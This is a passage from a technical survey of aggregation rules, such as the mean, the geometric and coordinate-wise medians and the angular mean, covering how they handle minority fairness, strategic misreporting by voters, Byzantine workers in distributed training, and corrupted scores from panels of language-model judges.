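Real participants do not form two uniform groups. Feffer and colleagues expect the problems to persist when preferences vary within groups, but their proofs don't cover that case. They work out the equilibria in two dimensions, and for higher dimensions they show only that any pure equilibrium must lie in the plane of the two true vectors. The restriction to vectors of length 1 also limits what a liar can do. If reports could have any length, a single participant could set the direction of the mean. Manipulation would be harder in practice, though, because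 Moral Machine visitors answered dilemmas rather than reporting vectors, so a manipulator would have to work out which answers produce the desired fit. The agreement formula is only approximate for real dilemmas, because the differences between their outcomes don't point equally in all directions. The website deliberately generated many dilemmas that contrast, for example, the old with the young.

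### Medians and silenced minorities

Replacing the mean with a median makes the minority's position worse. More than half of the reports in this model are identical, so the geometric median and the coordinate-wise median both equal the majority's vector (see the previous section for the geometric median). If everyone reports honestly, even a minority of 49 percent wins none of the disputed cases at any angle above zero.

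Honest reporting is at least stable here, since the majority already has everything it wants and the minority cannot change the result. Feffer and colleagues still suggest that the coordinate-wise median might be considered worse than the mean, because under the mean an honest minority gets some of what it wants.

The medians are robust because of the same property that makes them ignore the minority. A rule that uses only the reports cannot distinguish sincere voters from colluders who submit the same vector. If it gives a sincere 30 percent minority its share of the disputed cases, it gives the same share to an equally large group of hijacked accounts. To protect against colluders and still give a sincere minority its share, a developer needs information from outside the reports, such as evidence that each account belongs to a different person.

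The conflict is weaker when opinions are spread out, because the geometric median can then move in response to a minority. It is strongest when the majority shares one view and the minority shares another, which is also when the minority has most reason to worry about being outvoted every time.

### Random dictatorship

Feffer and colleagues also consider random dictatorship, which picks one participant at random and adopts that person's preference vector. It picks the minority's vector with probability α, so the minority's expected share of the disputed cases is exactly 30 percent at every angle. The rule is also strategyproof, because a participant's report matters only if that participant is picked, and then an honest report gives them the best outcome.

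The result still depends on chance. If the developer draws once for all cars, there is a 30 percent chance that the majority loses every disputed case for as long as the system runs. A new draw for each accident would even out the results over time, but two identical accidents could then end differently only because of the draw. Gibbard, whose theorem on random rules appeared earlier, called such lotteries unattractive because they leave too much to chance, and the economist Richard Zeckhauser doubted that one person's preferences should decide momentous social questions. Whom a car should hit is surely such a question. Feffer and colleagues do not recommend the rule outright, and they suggest that participants also need ways to debate their differences, which no formula for combining vectors provides.

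### The angular mean

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, looked for a single fixed vector that treats groups in proportion to their size. They propose the angular mean, the vector of length 1 that minimizes

α₁ω₁² + α₂ω₂² + … + αₙωₙ²,

where αᵢ is the share of voters who hold the i-th preference vector and ωᵢ is the angle between that vector and the result. Replacing the angles with straight-line distances would give the direction of the ordinary mean. With two groups, the angular mean lies a fraction α of the way along the arc from the majority to the minority instead of along the straight line. A 30 percent minority therefore wins exactly 30 percent of the disputed cases. At 150 degrees the angular mean is 45 degrees from the majority, while the ordinary mean is 18.8 degrees from it.

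For any number of groups, Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean is at most (1 − α)π from the vector of a group with share α. By the agreement formula, that group then agrees with the resulting order on at least a share α of all pairs of options, if the options vary equally in all directions. The proof is by contradiction. If some group were farther away, moving the angular mean along the great circle through that group's position, to a point on the group's other side, would lower the weighted sum of squared angles, but the angular mean already minimizes that sum. The angular mean has no known closed formula, so programmers search for it step by step, usually starting from the ordinary mean.

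This guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it counts all pairs, not just the disputed ones. Groups at 90 degrees already agree on half of all pairs. A median rule that decides every disputed pair against the 30 percent minority would therefore still agree with it on 50 percent of all pairs, more than the 30 percent it is entitled to. Such a rule would meet the standard up to an angle of 126 degrees. With more than two groups, the theorem does not guarantee any group a proportional share of the disputed cases. The entitlement also applies only to voters with identical vectors, so if all 137 voters in a dataset differ slightly, each is entitled to agree with just 1/137 of the pairs, or 0.7 percent.

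The guarantee also assumes that the reported vectors are true. In the example with groups at 90 degrees, the majority can tilt its reported vector 38.6 degrees further away from the minority's. The reports are then 128.6 degrees apart, and the angular mean lies 30 percent of the way along that arc, 38.6 degrees from the majority's report. This is the majority's true direction, so a minority that reports honestly again wins nothing.

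Baharav and colleagues compared the rules on preference vectors from Moral Machine (137 voters), from a study of kidney transplant priorities (404 voters) and from a food charity (19 voters). On the original data, the choice of rule hardly mattered. The Moral Machine vectors were on average 21 degrees apart, and at most 54. The ordinary and angular means differed by 0.03 degrees, and the geometric median was within one degree of both. At such angles, the two-group formula predicts that a 30 percent minority would win 28 to 30 percent of disputed cases under the ordinary mean, so the unfairness that Feffer and colleagues found would be slight on these data.

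To create stronger disagreement, Baharav and colleagues kept only the two features in each dataset that most spread out the voters' directions. They measured how often the worst-off voter agreed with the collective ranking of ten random options, and divided this by that voter's entitlement. A value below 1 means the rule gave at least one voter less agreement than they were entitled to.

| Data with two features | Mean | Geometric median | Angular mean | Borda count | Proportional Sequential Borda |
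|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 30 |
| Kidney transplants | 0.3 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 11 | 76 |
| Food charity | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5.7 |

Of the three rules that produce a fixed vector, only the angular mean reached 1 on all three datasets, but the geometric median scored higher on the kidney data and the Borda count scored higher on two of the three datasets. The multiples also make every rule look better than it is when there are many voters. For example, a value of 1.9 on the Moral Machine data means the worst-off voter agreed with only about 1.4 percent of the pairwise rankings.

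The angular mean had a clearer advantage in a harder test, which used small samples of voters chosen because they formed widely separated clusters. As the samples grew, its multiple rose roughly in proportion to the number of voters, so the worst-off voter's actual share of agreement stayed about constant. The multiples for the ordinary mean, the geometric median and the Borda count stayed near 1 and often fell below it.

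Proportional Sequential Borda, which Patrick Lederer proposed in 2025, did best in the table by a wide margin. It ranks the Borda winner first, reduces each voter's weight according to how much that voter contributed to the winner's score, and repeats the process for the next place, so that voters who contributed more have less influence on later places. Ten options form 45 pairs, and a group with 30 percent of the vote always agrees with the ranking on at least 13 of them. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed vector can guarantee this for every list of options, although the shortfall shrinks as the lists get longer.

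A car choosing between two outcomes has only one pair to rank, so one of two opposed groups loses completely under any rule. A rule can then be proportional only over many accidents. Chandak, Goel and Peters, in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), studied voting over a series of decisions, with one Moral Machine model for each country, instead of one for each participant, voting in each of 100 rounds. Polling so few models is much faster than polling 1.3 million, which removes most of the original reason for averaging. But a new vote for each decision is harder to predict than a score from fixed weights, which anyone can inspect before the car is on the road.

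## Voting on vectors with the geometric median

An online platform that lets its users decide what to recommend or remove has to set many numbers at once, such as a weight for each kind of content. El-Mhamdi and colleagues examine the geometric median as a voting rule for choosing these numbers. They expect activists, companies and politicians to misreport their preferences whenever doing so benefits them, so they ask how much a voter can gain by doing this.

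For a voter who wants the result of a rule f to be as close as possible to a target vector t, the strategic gain from reporting s instead of t is

‖f(t, others) − t‖ / ‖f(s, others) − t‖.

A gain of 1.15 means that honest reporting leaves the result 15 percent farther from the target than lying does. A rule is α-strategyproof if the gain never exceeds 1 + α, so α = 0 is ordinary strategyproofness. Under the mean, a voter who knows the other reports can place the result exactly on t, so the gain is infinite.

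### How far a minority can move the result

Suppose h honest voters face k colluders, with k smaller than h. Let g be the geometric median of the honest reports alone, and Δ the distance from g to the farthest of them. Seen from a point z at a distance D greater than Δ from g, all the honest reports lie within a cone around the direction of g. Each honest voter therefore pulls toward g with a force of at least √(1 − Δ²/D²), while the colluders together pull away with a force of at most k. The honest voters win whenever h√(1 − Δ²/D²) exceeds k, so the median cannot lie farther from g than

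Δ / √(1 − k²/h²).

Colluders who submit 30 percent of all reports can move the median at most 1.11Δ from g. The limit rises to 1.74Δ at 45 percent and 3.6Δ at 49 percent. But a single honest outlier can make Δ large, so the limit may be much larger than the distance the colluders could actually move the median.

*The poison of dimensionality* (2024) shows that k colluders can place the geometric median at a point where no honest report lies if and only if the honest voters' unit pulls there add up to a force of at most k. They can do this by all reporting that point. A single strategic voter can therefore move the median to any point where the other voters' combined pull is at most 1.

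### A gain of 15 percent with three voters

Suppose voter A reports (0, 0), voter B reports a point so far to the right that B always pulls horizontally, and voter C's target is (0, 4). If C reports this target honestly, the three unit pulls cancel only when they are 120 degrees apart. The median is then at about (1.15, 2), which is 2.31 from C's target.

C can reach any point where A and B together pull with a force of at most 1. These points form a wedge that opens to the right of A and extends 60 degrees above and below the horizontal. The closest point to (0, 4) in the wedge is about (1.73, 3), at a distance of 2, and C can make it the outcome by reporting it. The gain is 2.31/2 ≈ 1.15, or exactly 2/√3. The misreport moves the outcome 0.58 farther from (0, 4) on the first coordinate and 1 closer on the second.

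### Why no bound holds in every case

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the gain has no upper limit. Their proof uses four equal groups of voters, at (X, 1), (X, −1), (−X, 1) and (−X, −1), with X large, so the groups are far apart on the first coordinate and close together on the second. Without the strategic voter, the median is (0, 0).

The camps are all far away and close to the horizontal axis, so a small step to the right hardly changes their directions, while a small step up changes them much more. Near the center, the camps' combined pull back is X² times as strong after a step up as after a step of the same length to the right. The points that one voter can reach therefore form an ellipse X² times as wide as it is high. With X = 10 and 1,000 voters in the camps, the ellipse extends about 1.0 to each side of the center but only about 0.01 up and down.

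An honest vote usually doesn't produce the point of this ellipse nearest to the voter's target. Let the honest result be (g₁, g₂). The camps' resistance there is proportional to (g₁, X²g₂), and the voter's pull has to cancel it, so the target lies in the direction (g₁, X²g₂) from the result. If the result were the nearest point, the line from it to the target would be perpendicular to the edge of the ellipse, in the direction (g₁, X⁴g₂).

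If the honest result is a small multiple of (X³, 1), these directions are (X, 1) and (1, X). For X = 10 they are 79 degrees apart. By sliding the result along the edge of the ellipse, the voter can then get closer by a factor of up to

(1 + X²) / (2X),

which is about 5 for X = 10 and grows without limit as X does. The published proof uses a simpler lie and guarantees a quarter of this, which is also unbounded.

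The gain is a ratio, though, so it can be large even when the distance saved is tiny. In the proof, the target is V^(−3/2) from the honest result, where V is the number of other voters. With 1,000 other voters that is about 0.00003, so a fivefold gain brings the result less than 0.00003 closer to the target. In the same example, a voter whose target is (5, 5) can only reduce their distance from about 6.6 to 6.4, a gain of 3 percent. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that large gains require very precise target locations, and they expect strong incentives to misreport to be rare in practice.

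### A bound for large electorates

Their positive result concerns large electorates. Suppose the other voters' reports are independent draws from one smooth distribution, and let H be the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the average distance to a report, taken at the distribution's geometric median. H measures how sharply the average distance rises as a point moves away from the median in each direction. A voter at distance r from the median adds no curvature along the line toward them, but adds curvature proportional to 1/r in the directions perpendicular to it.

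The bound depends on the skewness of H:

SKEW(H) = max over x of ‖x‖ ‖Hx‖ / (x · Hx) − 1.

The fraction is one divided by the cosine of the angle between x and Hx, so the skewness measures how far H can turn a vector. The theorem states that, for any fixed margin, however small, the probability that some target and lie give a gain above 1 + SKEW(H) plus that margin approaches zero as the number of voters grows. The proof works because the set of results one voter can reach shrinks as voters are added and becomes almost exactly an ellipse.

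In two dimensions, the skewness depends only on the ratio Λ between the larger and the smaller eigenvalue of H, which are the resistances along the two principal directions:

SKEW(H) = (1 + Λ) / (2√Λ) − 1.

| Eigenvalue ratio Λ | Bound on the gain from lying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 100 | 405% |

The theorem, however, assumes at least five dimensions, where El-Mhamdi and colleagues show only that the skewness lies between this value and Λ − 1. The Kantorovich inequality, a standard result, implies that the skewness equals this value in any number of dimensions. If we square the fraction and write w for H^(1/2)x, we get (w · Hw)(w · H⁻¹w)/(w · w)², whose maximum is (1 + Λ)²/(4Λ). The table therefore also holds where the theorem applies, with Λ as the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest.

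The proof assumes five dimensions because it has to control high derivatives of the distance function. These become very large near a voter's own report, and the proof cannot average them out in fewer dimensions. The bound may well hold in two dimensions, but the theorem does not establish this. The theorem also covers only one liar at a time and does not specify how many voters are enough.

The researchers ran one experiment, in two dimensions. They drew 500,000 vectors from a normal distribution with variance c on one coordinate and 1/c on the other, and added 5,000 strategic voters who shared a target. They chose a target that looked vulnerable and searched a grid of nearby points for the best false report. The gain from misreporting rose with c, as the theory predicts. A grid search can miss a better false report, so the measured gains are lower bounds.

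Wide disagreement alone does not produce gains like those in the proof. A normal distribution ten times as wide as it is high has a Λ of only about 2.7, and the formula gives 13 percent. The four camps with X = 10 have the same proportions, but their Λ is 100 and the formula gives 405 percent. The normal distribution puts many voters close to the median on every side, and they resist a step to the right almost as much as a step up, while the camps leave the middle empty. A developer who wants to estimate the incentive to lie should therefore calculate the Hessian from the reports rather than rely on the spread of each coordinate.

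### The incentive to exaggerate on polarized dimensions

In both examples, the median moves more easily along the dimension on which voters disagree most. Each voter pulls on the median with only one unit of force, which moves it farther when directed along that dimension. The best lie is therefore a report closer than the voter's true position to the line along which the other reports are spread. A voter who cares equally about a polarized issue and a less polarized one will overstate their position on the first relative to the second.

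El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that if many voters lie in this way, the reports become flatter than the true preferences, which gives everyone a stronger reason to flatten their own reports. Eventually, the result could depend only on the most polarized dimension. This is a conjecture drawn from the proof. The experiment doesn't test it, because its strategic voters respond to a fixed population.

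The incentive is stronger if voters care more about the polarized dimension. Suppose the resistance is 1 along that dimension and 4 along the other, and a voter weighs distance along the polarized dimension Y times as heavily. Measured in the voter's own terms, the eigenvalue ratio is 4Y². The bound is 25 percent when Y = 1 and 112.5 percent when Y = 2. When Y = 1/2, the ratio is 1 and the incentive disappears. People often care most about polarized issues, so Y seems likely to exceed 1.

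### The skewed geometric median

To counter this, El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose the skewed geometric median. It multiplies every report by a matrix Σ, takes the geometric median of the results, and multiplies that by the inverse of Σ. They intend it to weaken voters' pulls along polarized dimensions and strengthen them along the others, so that voters lose less by expressing their preferences on less polarized issues.

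The right Σ depends on how heavily voters weigh each direction. If a matrix S describes a voter's weights, the bound becomes SKEW(S⁻¹H_ΣS⁻¹), where H_Σ is the Hessian under the skewed rule. The bound is zero when H_Σ is proportional to S². The printed theorem has the square root of S instead of S², but the paper's appendix derives S². The researchers only sketch the proof of this result. They also show that no single Σ removes the incentive for both of two voters whose matrices S are not proportional, and they leave open which Σ would be the best compromise.

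They also leave open whether a suitable Σ always exists and how to compute it, which is difficult because changing Σ also changes the Hessian. The four camps show that a suitable matrix need not exist, even if all voters weigh the two dimensions equally. Stretching the first axis by a factor σ moves the camps to (±σX, ±1). In the stretched space, the resistances along the two axes are in the ratio 1 to σ²X². Converting back to the original space multiplies the first resistance by σ², so the ratio is again 1 to X², whatever σ is. A matrix that also tilts the axes only makes the eigenvalue ratio larger. The skewed rule therefore offers no improvement in the example that the researchers use to show the ordinary rule's weakness.

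An obvious choice of Σ can make the problem worse. For the normal distribution that is ten times as wide as it is high, a developer might compress the wide axis until the distribution is round. If voters weigh the original dimensions equally, this raises the bound from 13 to 405 percent. The result moves straight toward an honest target in the compressed space, but the reachable set in the original space is an ellipse ten times as wide as it is high, so the honest result can be far from the best reachable one. The matrix that removes the incentive instead stretches the wide axis by a factor of about 1.8, which strengthens the pulls along it. Developers can't rely on the proposal until there is a method for finding Σ.

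### The coordinate-wise median as the alternative

With an odd number of voters, the coordinate-wise median gives a single voter no reason to lie. On any one coordinate, a voter whose target is below the median can only leave the median in place or push it up by lying, and the reverse holds for a voter whose target is above it. The voter also can't trade one coordinate against another, because each voter has a full unit of force on every coordinate, whereas under the geometric median a voter has one unit to divide among them. The coordinate-wise median remains strategyproof when voters weigh the coordinates differently, which no choice of Σ achieves for the skewed geometric median.

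However, the rule has to fix its axes, because the result depends on them. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give an example with three reports at (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 1), whose coordinate-wise median is (1, 1). Turning the axes by 45 degrees changes the median to (1.5, 1.5). *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median* (2026) studies a version that draws the axes at random. This version is still strategyproof, because honest reporting is best whichever axes are drawn, but the same reports can produce different results.

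The coordinate-wise median can also fall outside the convex hull of the reports (the set of all their weighted averages). In the earlier example, the reports (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) gave (0, 0, 0), while the geometric median gave (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If the vectors are divisions of a budget, (0, 0, 0) means that none of it is spent. These medians can't be rescaled to add up to 1, and when rescaling is possible, the rule loses its main advantage, strategyproofness. *Settling the Score* (2023) shows that the median rule for dividing a budget is not strategyproof with three or more options. Some other budget rules are strategyproof, so a developer whose weights must sum to 1 has better choices than a rescaled coordinate-wise median.

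The same example shows that strategyproofness protects only against voters who act alone. Each of the three voters' targets is at a distance of 1 from (0, 0, 0). If the first two voters both report (½, ½, 0), that becomes the result, which is 0.71 from each of their targets and 1.22 from the third voter's.

### What strategyproofness rules out

Could some other rule have the geometric median's independence from the axes and still be strategyproof? In two dimensions, researchers have known since the 1980s that the strategyproof rules which are continuous and treat all voters alike are the coordinate-wise median and its variants. Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, extends a result of this kind to any number of dimensions. He considers strategyproof rules with four further properties:

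- the rule treats all voters alike;
- if all voters report the same vector, that vector is the result;
- if all reports shift by the same amount, so does the result;
- no single voter can move the result without limit.

Every such rule must use one fixed set of perpendicular axes and, on each axis, pick the value at a fixed position in the sorted order, such as the median or the second-lowest. With three voters, the coordinate-wise median is the only such rule. The geometric median of three or more voters also has the four listed properties as long as the reports do not all lie on one line, but it is not strategyproof because it does not depend on the axes.

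The coordinate-wise median can give a larger total distance than the geometric median, which minimizes it by definition. With the three reports above, the distances to the coordinate-wise median, (0, 0, 0), add up to 3, against 2.45 for the geometric median. Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation Guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ*, prove that the total is never more than about 1.55 times the minimum, in any number of dimensions. Jia adds that, for three or more voters, no strategyproof rule that treats all voters alike has a better worst case. An increase of at most about 55 percent is modest if the voters are determined to manipulate, but it brings no benefit if they are honest.

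### When everyone misreports

The results so far compare one voter's lie with that voter's honest report. *The Price of Anarchy in Spatial Social Choice* (Bailey and Tovey, 2025) studies what happens when all voters lie at once. It considers equilibria, in which no voter can do better by changing their report, and assumes that nobody tells a bigger lie than they need to. The price of anarchy is the total true cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the total true cost under honest reporting.

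If voters may report any point in a box, the coordinate-wise median has a price of anarchy of 1, so lying does not raise the voters' total cost. The mean's price of anarchy grows in proportion to the number of voters when the cost is squared distance. The geometric median's is infinite, at least when there is an even number of voters, four or more, and ties are broken at the midpoint.

For example, suppose one voter's target is (0, 0.01) and everyone else's is (0, 0), but half of the voters report (−1, 1) and the other half report (1, 1). Every point between the two camps is then a geometric median, and the tie-break selects (0, 1), about 1 away from what everybody wants. If one voter in the right camp reports honestly instead, the left camp still has half of all the reports at a single point, while the other reports no longer all pull in the same direction, so the median jumps to (−1, 1).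 This is worse for that voter, so nobody has a reason to be the first to report honestly. The equilibrium requires an exact tie between two camps that each report a single point, and the theorem does not cover electorates in which the geometric median is always unique.

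## Panels of AI judges that score by mean or by geometric median

The geometric median entered machine learning as a defense against faulty computers. Developers split the training of a large model among many machines, called workers. At every step, each worker sends a server a gradient, a vector that shows how to change the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The server usually takes the mean of these vectors. A worker with failing hardware, or one that an attacker controls, can send any vector. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that no linear combination of the workers' vectors tolerates even one such worker.

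Their own remedy was a rule called Krum, which scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbors and adopts the vector with the lowest score. To decide how many neighbors to count, the developer must know roughly how many workers are faulty. The geometric median doesn't require this number, as *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) points out. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) applied the geometric median to federated learning, in which phones or other devices train a shared model without handing over their data. Computing the median is difficult there because the vectors have one coordinate for every parameter. *FedSECA* (2024), which tests a rival method, stops the Weiszfeld iteration after three steps.

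Researchers have not settled on one rule since. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) deals with workers that hold different data, which can make an honest vector look faulty. It gives Krum a robustness constant, which limits the squared error relative to the spread of the honest vectors. For f faulty workers among n, the constant is 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)), which is 8 for two faulty workers in ten and 18 for four. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026) revisits MultiKrum, a variant that averages several of the vectors Krum rates best, and the question of which notion of robustness is optimal.

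### Three judges instead of a thousand workers

A panel of language models that grade answers poses the same problem on a much smaller scale. Developers use such models, called judges, because human grading is slow, and they use several because each judge has its own biases. PoLL, a method from 2024, takes the mean of the judges' scores. ROPOLL, which Acharya and colleagues at Amazon Web Services presented at an ICML workshop in 2026, instead takes the geometric median of the score vectors. This calculation takes microseconds because the vectors are few and short, while each judge takes seconds to grade an answer.

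Suppose two judges score an answer (3, 3) and (3, 2) for correctness and clarity on a scale from 0 to 4. The program that extracts the scores can't read the third judge's output, so it records (0, 0). The mean is (2, 1.67). The geometric median is (3, 2), because the three scores form a triangle with an angle of 124 degrees at that point, and the geometric median of a triangle's corners is any corner with an angle of at least 120 degrees.

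If the first judge fails as well, the reports are (0, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 0). The geometric median is now (0, 0), since two of the three reports are identical. The mean is (1, 0.67), which is also bad but closer to the working judge's scores.

### The mean's unbounded bias

Acharya and colleagues use Huber's contamination model, a standard model in robust statistics. Judge i's report comes from the mixture

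(1 − αᵢ)Pᵢ + αᵢQᵢ,

where αᵢ is the probability that the judge fails on a given answer. Pᵢ is the distribution of its reports when it works, which is centered on the true scores y, and Qᵢ can be any distribution. The basic model also assumes that judges err independently. It covers corrupted reports but not strategic voters.

If μᵢ is judge i's average report when it fails, the expected mean of N judges is

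y + (1/N) Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y).

Suppose one judge on a panel of three scores 10 percent of answers too high by D. The panel's mean score is then too high by D/30 on average, and this error grows without limit as D does. Adding judges doesn't remove the problem, because D can grow in proportion to the size of the panel.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that scores can be wrong by any amount. On a scale from 0 to 4, D is at most 4 and the bias in this example is at most 0.13. One failed judge in three can move each score of a single answer by at most 1.33. A judge or parser could in principle return an enormous number, but among the real scores that Acharya and colleagues collected on this scale, the furthest outside it was −1. A developer can rule out larger errors by rejecting any score that is off the scale.

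### How the geometric median's error grows

For the geometric median the researchers rely on a lemma that Stanislav Minsker published in 2015. If at least a share 1 − a of the reports lie within a distance r of the true scores, the geometric median lies within

r(1 − a)/√(1 − 2a)

of them, wherever the other reports are. The factor is the one from the previous section, where it limited how far a minority of colluders can move the median.

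| Share a of bad reports | Factor |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.006 |
| 25% | 1.061 |
| 33% (one judge in three) | 1.155 |
| 40% | 1.342 |

If two of three judges are within one point of the truth, the geometric median is within 1.155 points of it, whatever the third judge reports.

Most of the error therefore comes from r, which grows with the number of scores. If a working judge's error has standard deviation σ on each of d scores, its typical distance from the truth is σ√d. Greater distance also weakens the working judges' resistance. Suppose a share a of a large panel fails in the same direction and pulls with a combined force of a. When the median moves a short distance δ from the truth, each working judge pulls back by only about δ/(σ√d), because a distant point's direction changes slowly. The forces balance when (1 − a)δ/(σ√d) = a, which gives

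δ = σ√d · a/(1 − a).

For σ = 0.3, five scores and 30 percent of judges corrupted, this is 0.287. In a simulation with these values, the geometric median's error settled at about that level as the panel grew. The mean's error was about 6.7, because the failed judges gave every score 10 points too high.

No rule can remove this kind of error altogether, because corrupted reports can imitate honest noise. Acharya and colleagues prove that every rule's worst-case error is at least proportional to

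σ(√(d/N) + a/(1 − a)).

The Tukey halfspace median, another generalization of the median, avoids the factor of √d that the geometric median has in the part of its error due to corruption, but it is very hard to compute in high dimensions. With five scores, √d is only about 2.2, so the geometric median seems a reasonable compromise.

Their probabilistic guarantee is much weaker than the lemma. Its upper limit on the error doesn't shrink as judges are added, although they claim in the abstract that it matches the lower limit in the √(d/N) term. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2), where β is a safety margin that must stay below 1/2 − a. For three judges, the guaranteed probability is at most 31 percent, so the case for small panels depends on the experiments.

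### Thirteen judges and four kinds of corruption

The experiments used 13 openly available models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. The researchers formed four panels of three from these models, and each panel had 21 to 89 billion parameters in total. The judges graded answers from three benchmarks. HelpSteer 2 has five scores per answer from human graders, on a scale from 0 to 4. UltraFeedback has four scores per answer from GPT-4, on a scale from 1 to 5. HelpSteer 3 has one number for how much better one answer is than another.

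They then replaced individual reports, each from one judge on one answer, with corrupted ones at rates from 0 to 50 percent. The table gives the results as root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error.

| What replaces the report | Geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|
| Zero on every score | Within 0.3 points |
| Each true score mirrored on the scale | Within 0.3 points |
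| Each score set to the lowest or highest value at random | Lower error at every rate from 10% up |
| Each true score plus 10 plus extreme random noise | Error 10 to 1,000 times lower |

The last row matters least, although it looks the most impressive. On HelpSteer 2 at 40 percent corruption, the mean had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median about 9.2. Both methods are useless here, because scores run from 0 to 4 and even the worst possible guess is off by only 4. The geometric median does badly because, at this corruption rate, two or more of the three judges fail on 35 percent of answers.

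Corruption with random extremes is a fairer test because every score stays on the scale. At 30 percent corruption on HelpSteer 2, the 38-billion-parameter panel of three judges had an error of about 1.45 with the mean and 1.18 with the geometric median, roughly 19 percent lower.

Mistral Large 3, a single judge with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. That is 1.31 times the error of the small panel, which is one-eighteenth its size. The researchers had replaced 30 percent of the large model's reports with random extreme values, and with a single judge, there are no other reports to offset them. Without corruption, the errors of the 13 single judges on this benchmark ran from roughly 0.95 to 1.25. The result is evidence for adding a second and third judge when judges fail often, but it doesn't show that small panels grade better than a large model that works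 properly.

### Failures that coincide and failures that scatter

The geometric median clearly outperforms the mean when the corrupted scores are random extremes, but not when they are zeros. Acharya and colleagues suggest that this is because zeros and mirrored scores leave the mean roughly in place. That explanation would hold if the corrupted scores lay near the middle of the scale, but a zero lies at the end of it.

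A likelier reason is that failed judges who all report zeros agree with each other. Suppose working judges are exactly right, and each of three judges reports zeros with probability p, at a distance m from the truth. The geometric median is off by m whenever two or three judges fail, while the mean is off by m/3 for each failure. The average squared errors are

geometric median: m²(3p² − 2p³)

mean: m²(p + 2p²)/3.

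The mean and the geometric median are equally accurate at p = 1/6. The geometric median is more accurate at lower rates, and the mean is more accurate at higher ones. At 30 percent, the root-mean-square error is 0.46m for the geometric median and 0.40m for the mean. The same calculation applies to mirrored scores because they coincide in the same way.

Judges that fail by reporting random extremes usually report different ones. If the one working judge reports (2, 2) and the failed ones report (0, 4) and (4, 4), the geometric median is (2, 2.85), because the failed judges' pulls along the first coordinate cancel. The mean is (2, 3.33) and the coordinate-wise median is (2, 4). The geometric median is the closest of the three to the truth, even though two of the three judges have failed.

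This also fits the one case in which the coordinate-wise median did worse than the geometric median, which was against random extremes. It did about as well against zeros, mirrored scores and far outliers. On HelpSteer 3 the two medians are identical, because with a single score per answer both are the ordinary median.

The coordinate-wise median has an advantage that the experiments did not test. Suppose each of three judges misjudges a different attribute and the reports are (0, 3, 3), (3, 0, 3) and (3, 3, 0). The coordinate-wise median is (3, 3, 3), which is right on every attribute. The geometric median is (2, 2, 2), the same as the mean, since no report is right on all three attributes. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* notes more generally that the coordinate-wise median can tolerate bad values scattered over different workers and coordinates, but the geometric median can't. It is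 not unusual for a judge to be good at assessing clarity and poor at checking facts, so this pattern could well be common.

### The cost on clean data

When no corruption was added, the geometric median's error was between 0.01 and 6.4 percent higher than the mean's, with a median increase of 0.9 percent. This small loss of accuracy is worth accepting for protection against serious failures if they occur at all often.

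The researchers also tested benign errors by replacing some reports with the true scores plus random noise of standard deviation 0.8. As expected, the mean did slightly better than both medians. But all three rules became more accurate as more reports were replaced, which suggests that the artificial reports were more accurate than the judges' own. The test confirms that the mean is a good choice when errors are harmless noise, but it doesn't show how the rules compare when judges become less precise than usual.

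### Shared errors and the size of the panel

Averaging helps most when judges make different mistakes. If every pair of judges has errors with correlation γ, a panel of N is worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)γ)

independent judges, which never exceeds 1/γ. Acharya and colleagues measured average correlations of 0.49 on both HelpSteer benchmarks and 0.71 on UltraFeedback. By this formula three judges are worth about 1.5 and 1.2 independent ones, and no panel could be worth more than about 2.0 and 1.4.

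These correlations are between scores, but the formula requires correlations between errors. Competent judges' scores should correlate because some answers are better than others. A second measurement, which records how often judges are close to the reference scores on the same answers, is closer to what the formula requires and gives correlations of 0.45 to 0.53. Some of this may come from odd reference scores, which make every judge look wrong on the same answer. The researchers extended their guarantee to correlated judges, but it requires a panel equivalent to more than four independent judges, and no panel can reach that at these correlations.

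Neither rule corrects a bias that the whole panel shares. On UltraFeedback, three Claude 4.5 models scored truthfulness 0.70 to 0.80 points lower on average than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 may have been too generous, but if it was right, a panel of these three would be too harsh under either rule. The mean can be better than the geometric median when biases point in opposite directions. On truthfulness, Gemma 4B scored 0.52 points too high, Magistral Small 0.40 too high and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.80 too low. The mean of these biases is 0.04, and their ordinary median is 0.40.

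The added corruption affected each judge separately. In practice, a prompt that makes one model refuse to answer may make others refuse too, and a panel of three is guaranteed to tolerate only one failure.

The researchers recommend about three judges for pools like theirs, because errors fell sharply from one judge to three and hardly changed with a fourth. But adding a fourth judge is a poor test of robustness, because two judges that fail in the same way still make up half of the panel. A panel of five can tolerate two failures. If each judge fails independently on 10 percent of answers, the chance that a majority fails is 2.8 percent with three judges and 0.9 percent with five.

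### At natural failure rates

All these corruption rates are much higher than the failure rates the researchers observed. The parser failed to read 0.59 percent of the judges' outputs on HelpSteer 2, with a maximum of 2.4 percent for any one judge, and practically none on UltraFeedback. On the 100 HelpSteer 3 samples in the published data, the average was 3.38 percent. Acharya and colleagues also report a rate of 33 percent for Gemma 4B, the smallest judge, but their chart of the 13 judges stops at 16 percent. The totals in their data suggest the 33 percent belongs to one of three Claude models that graded only this benchmark.

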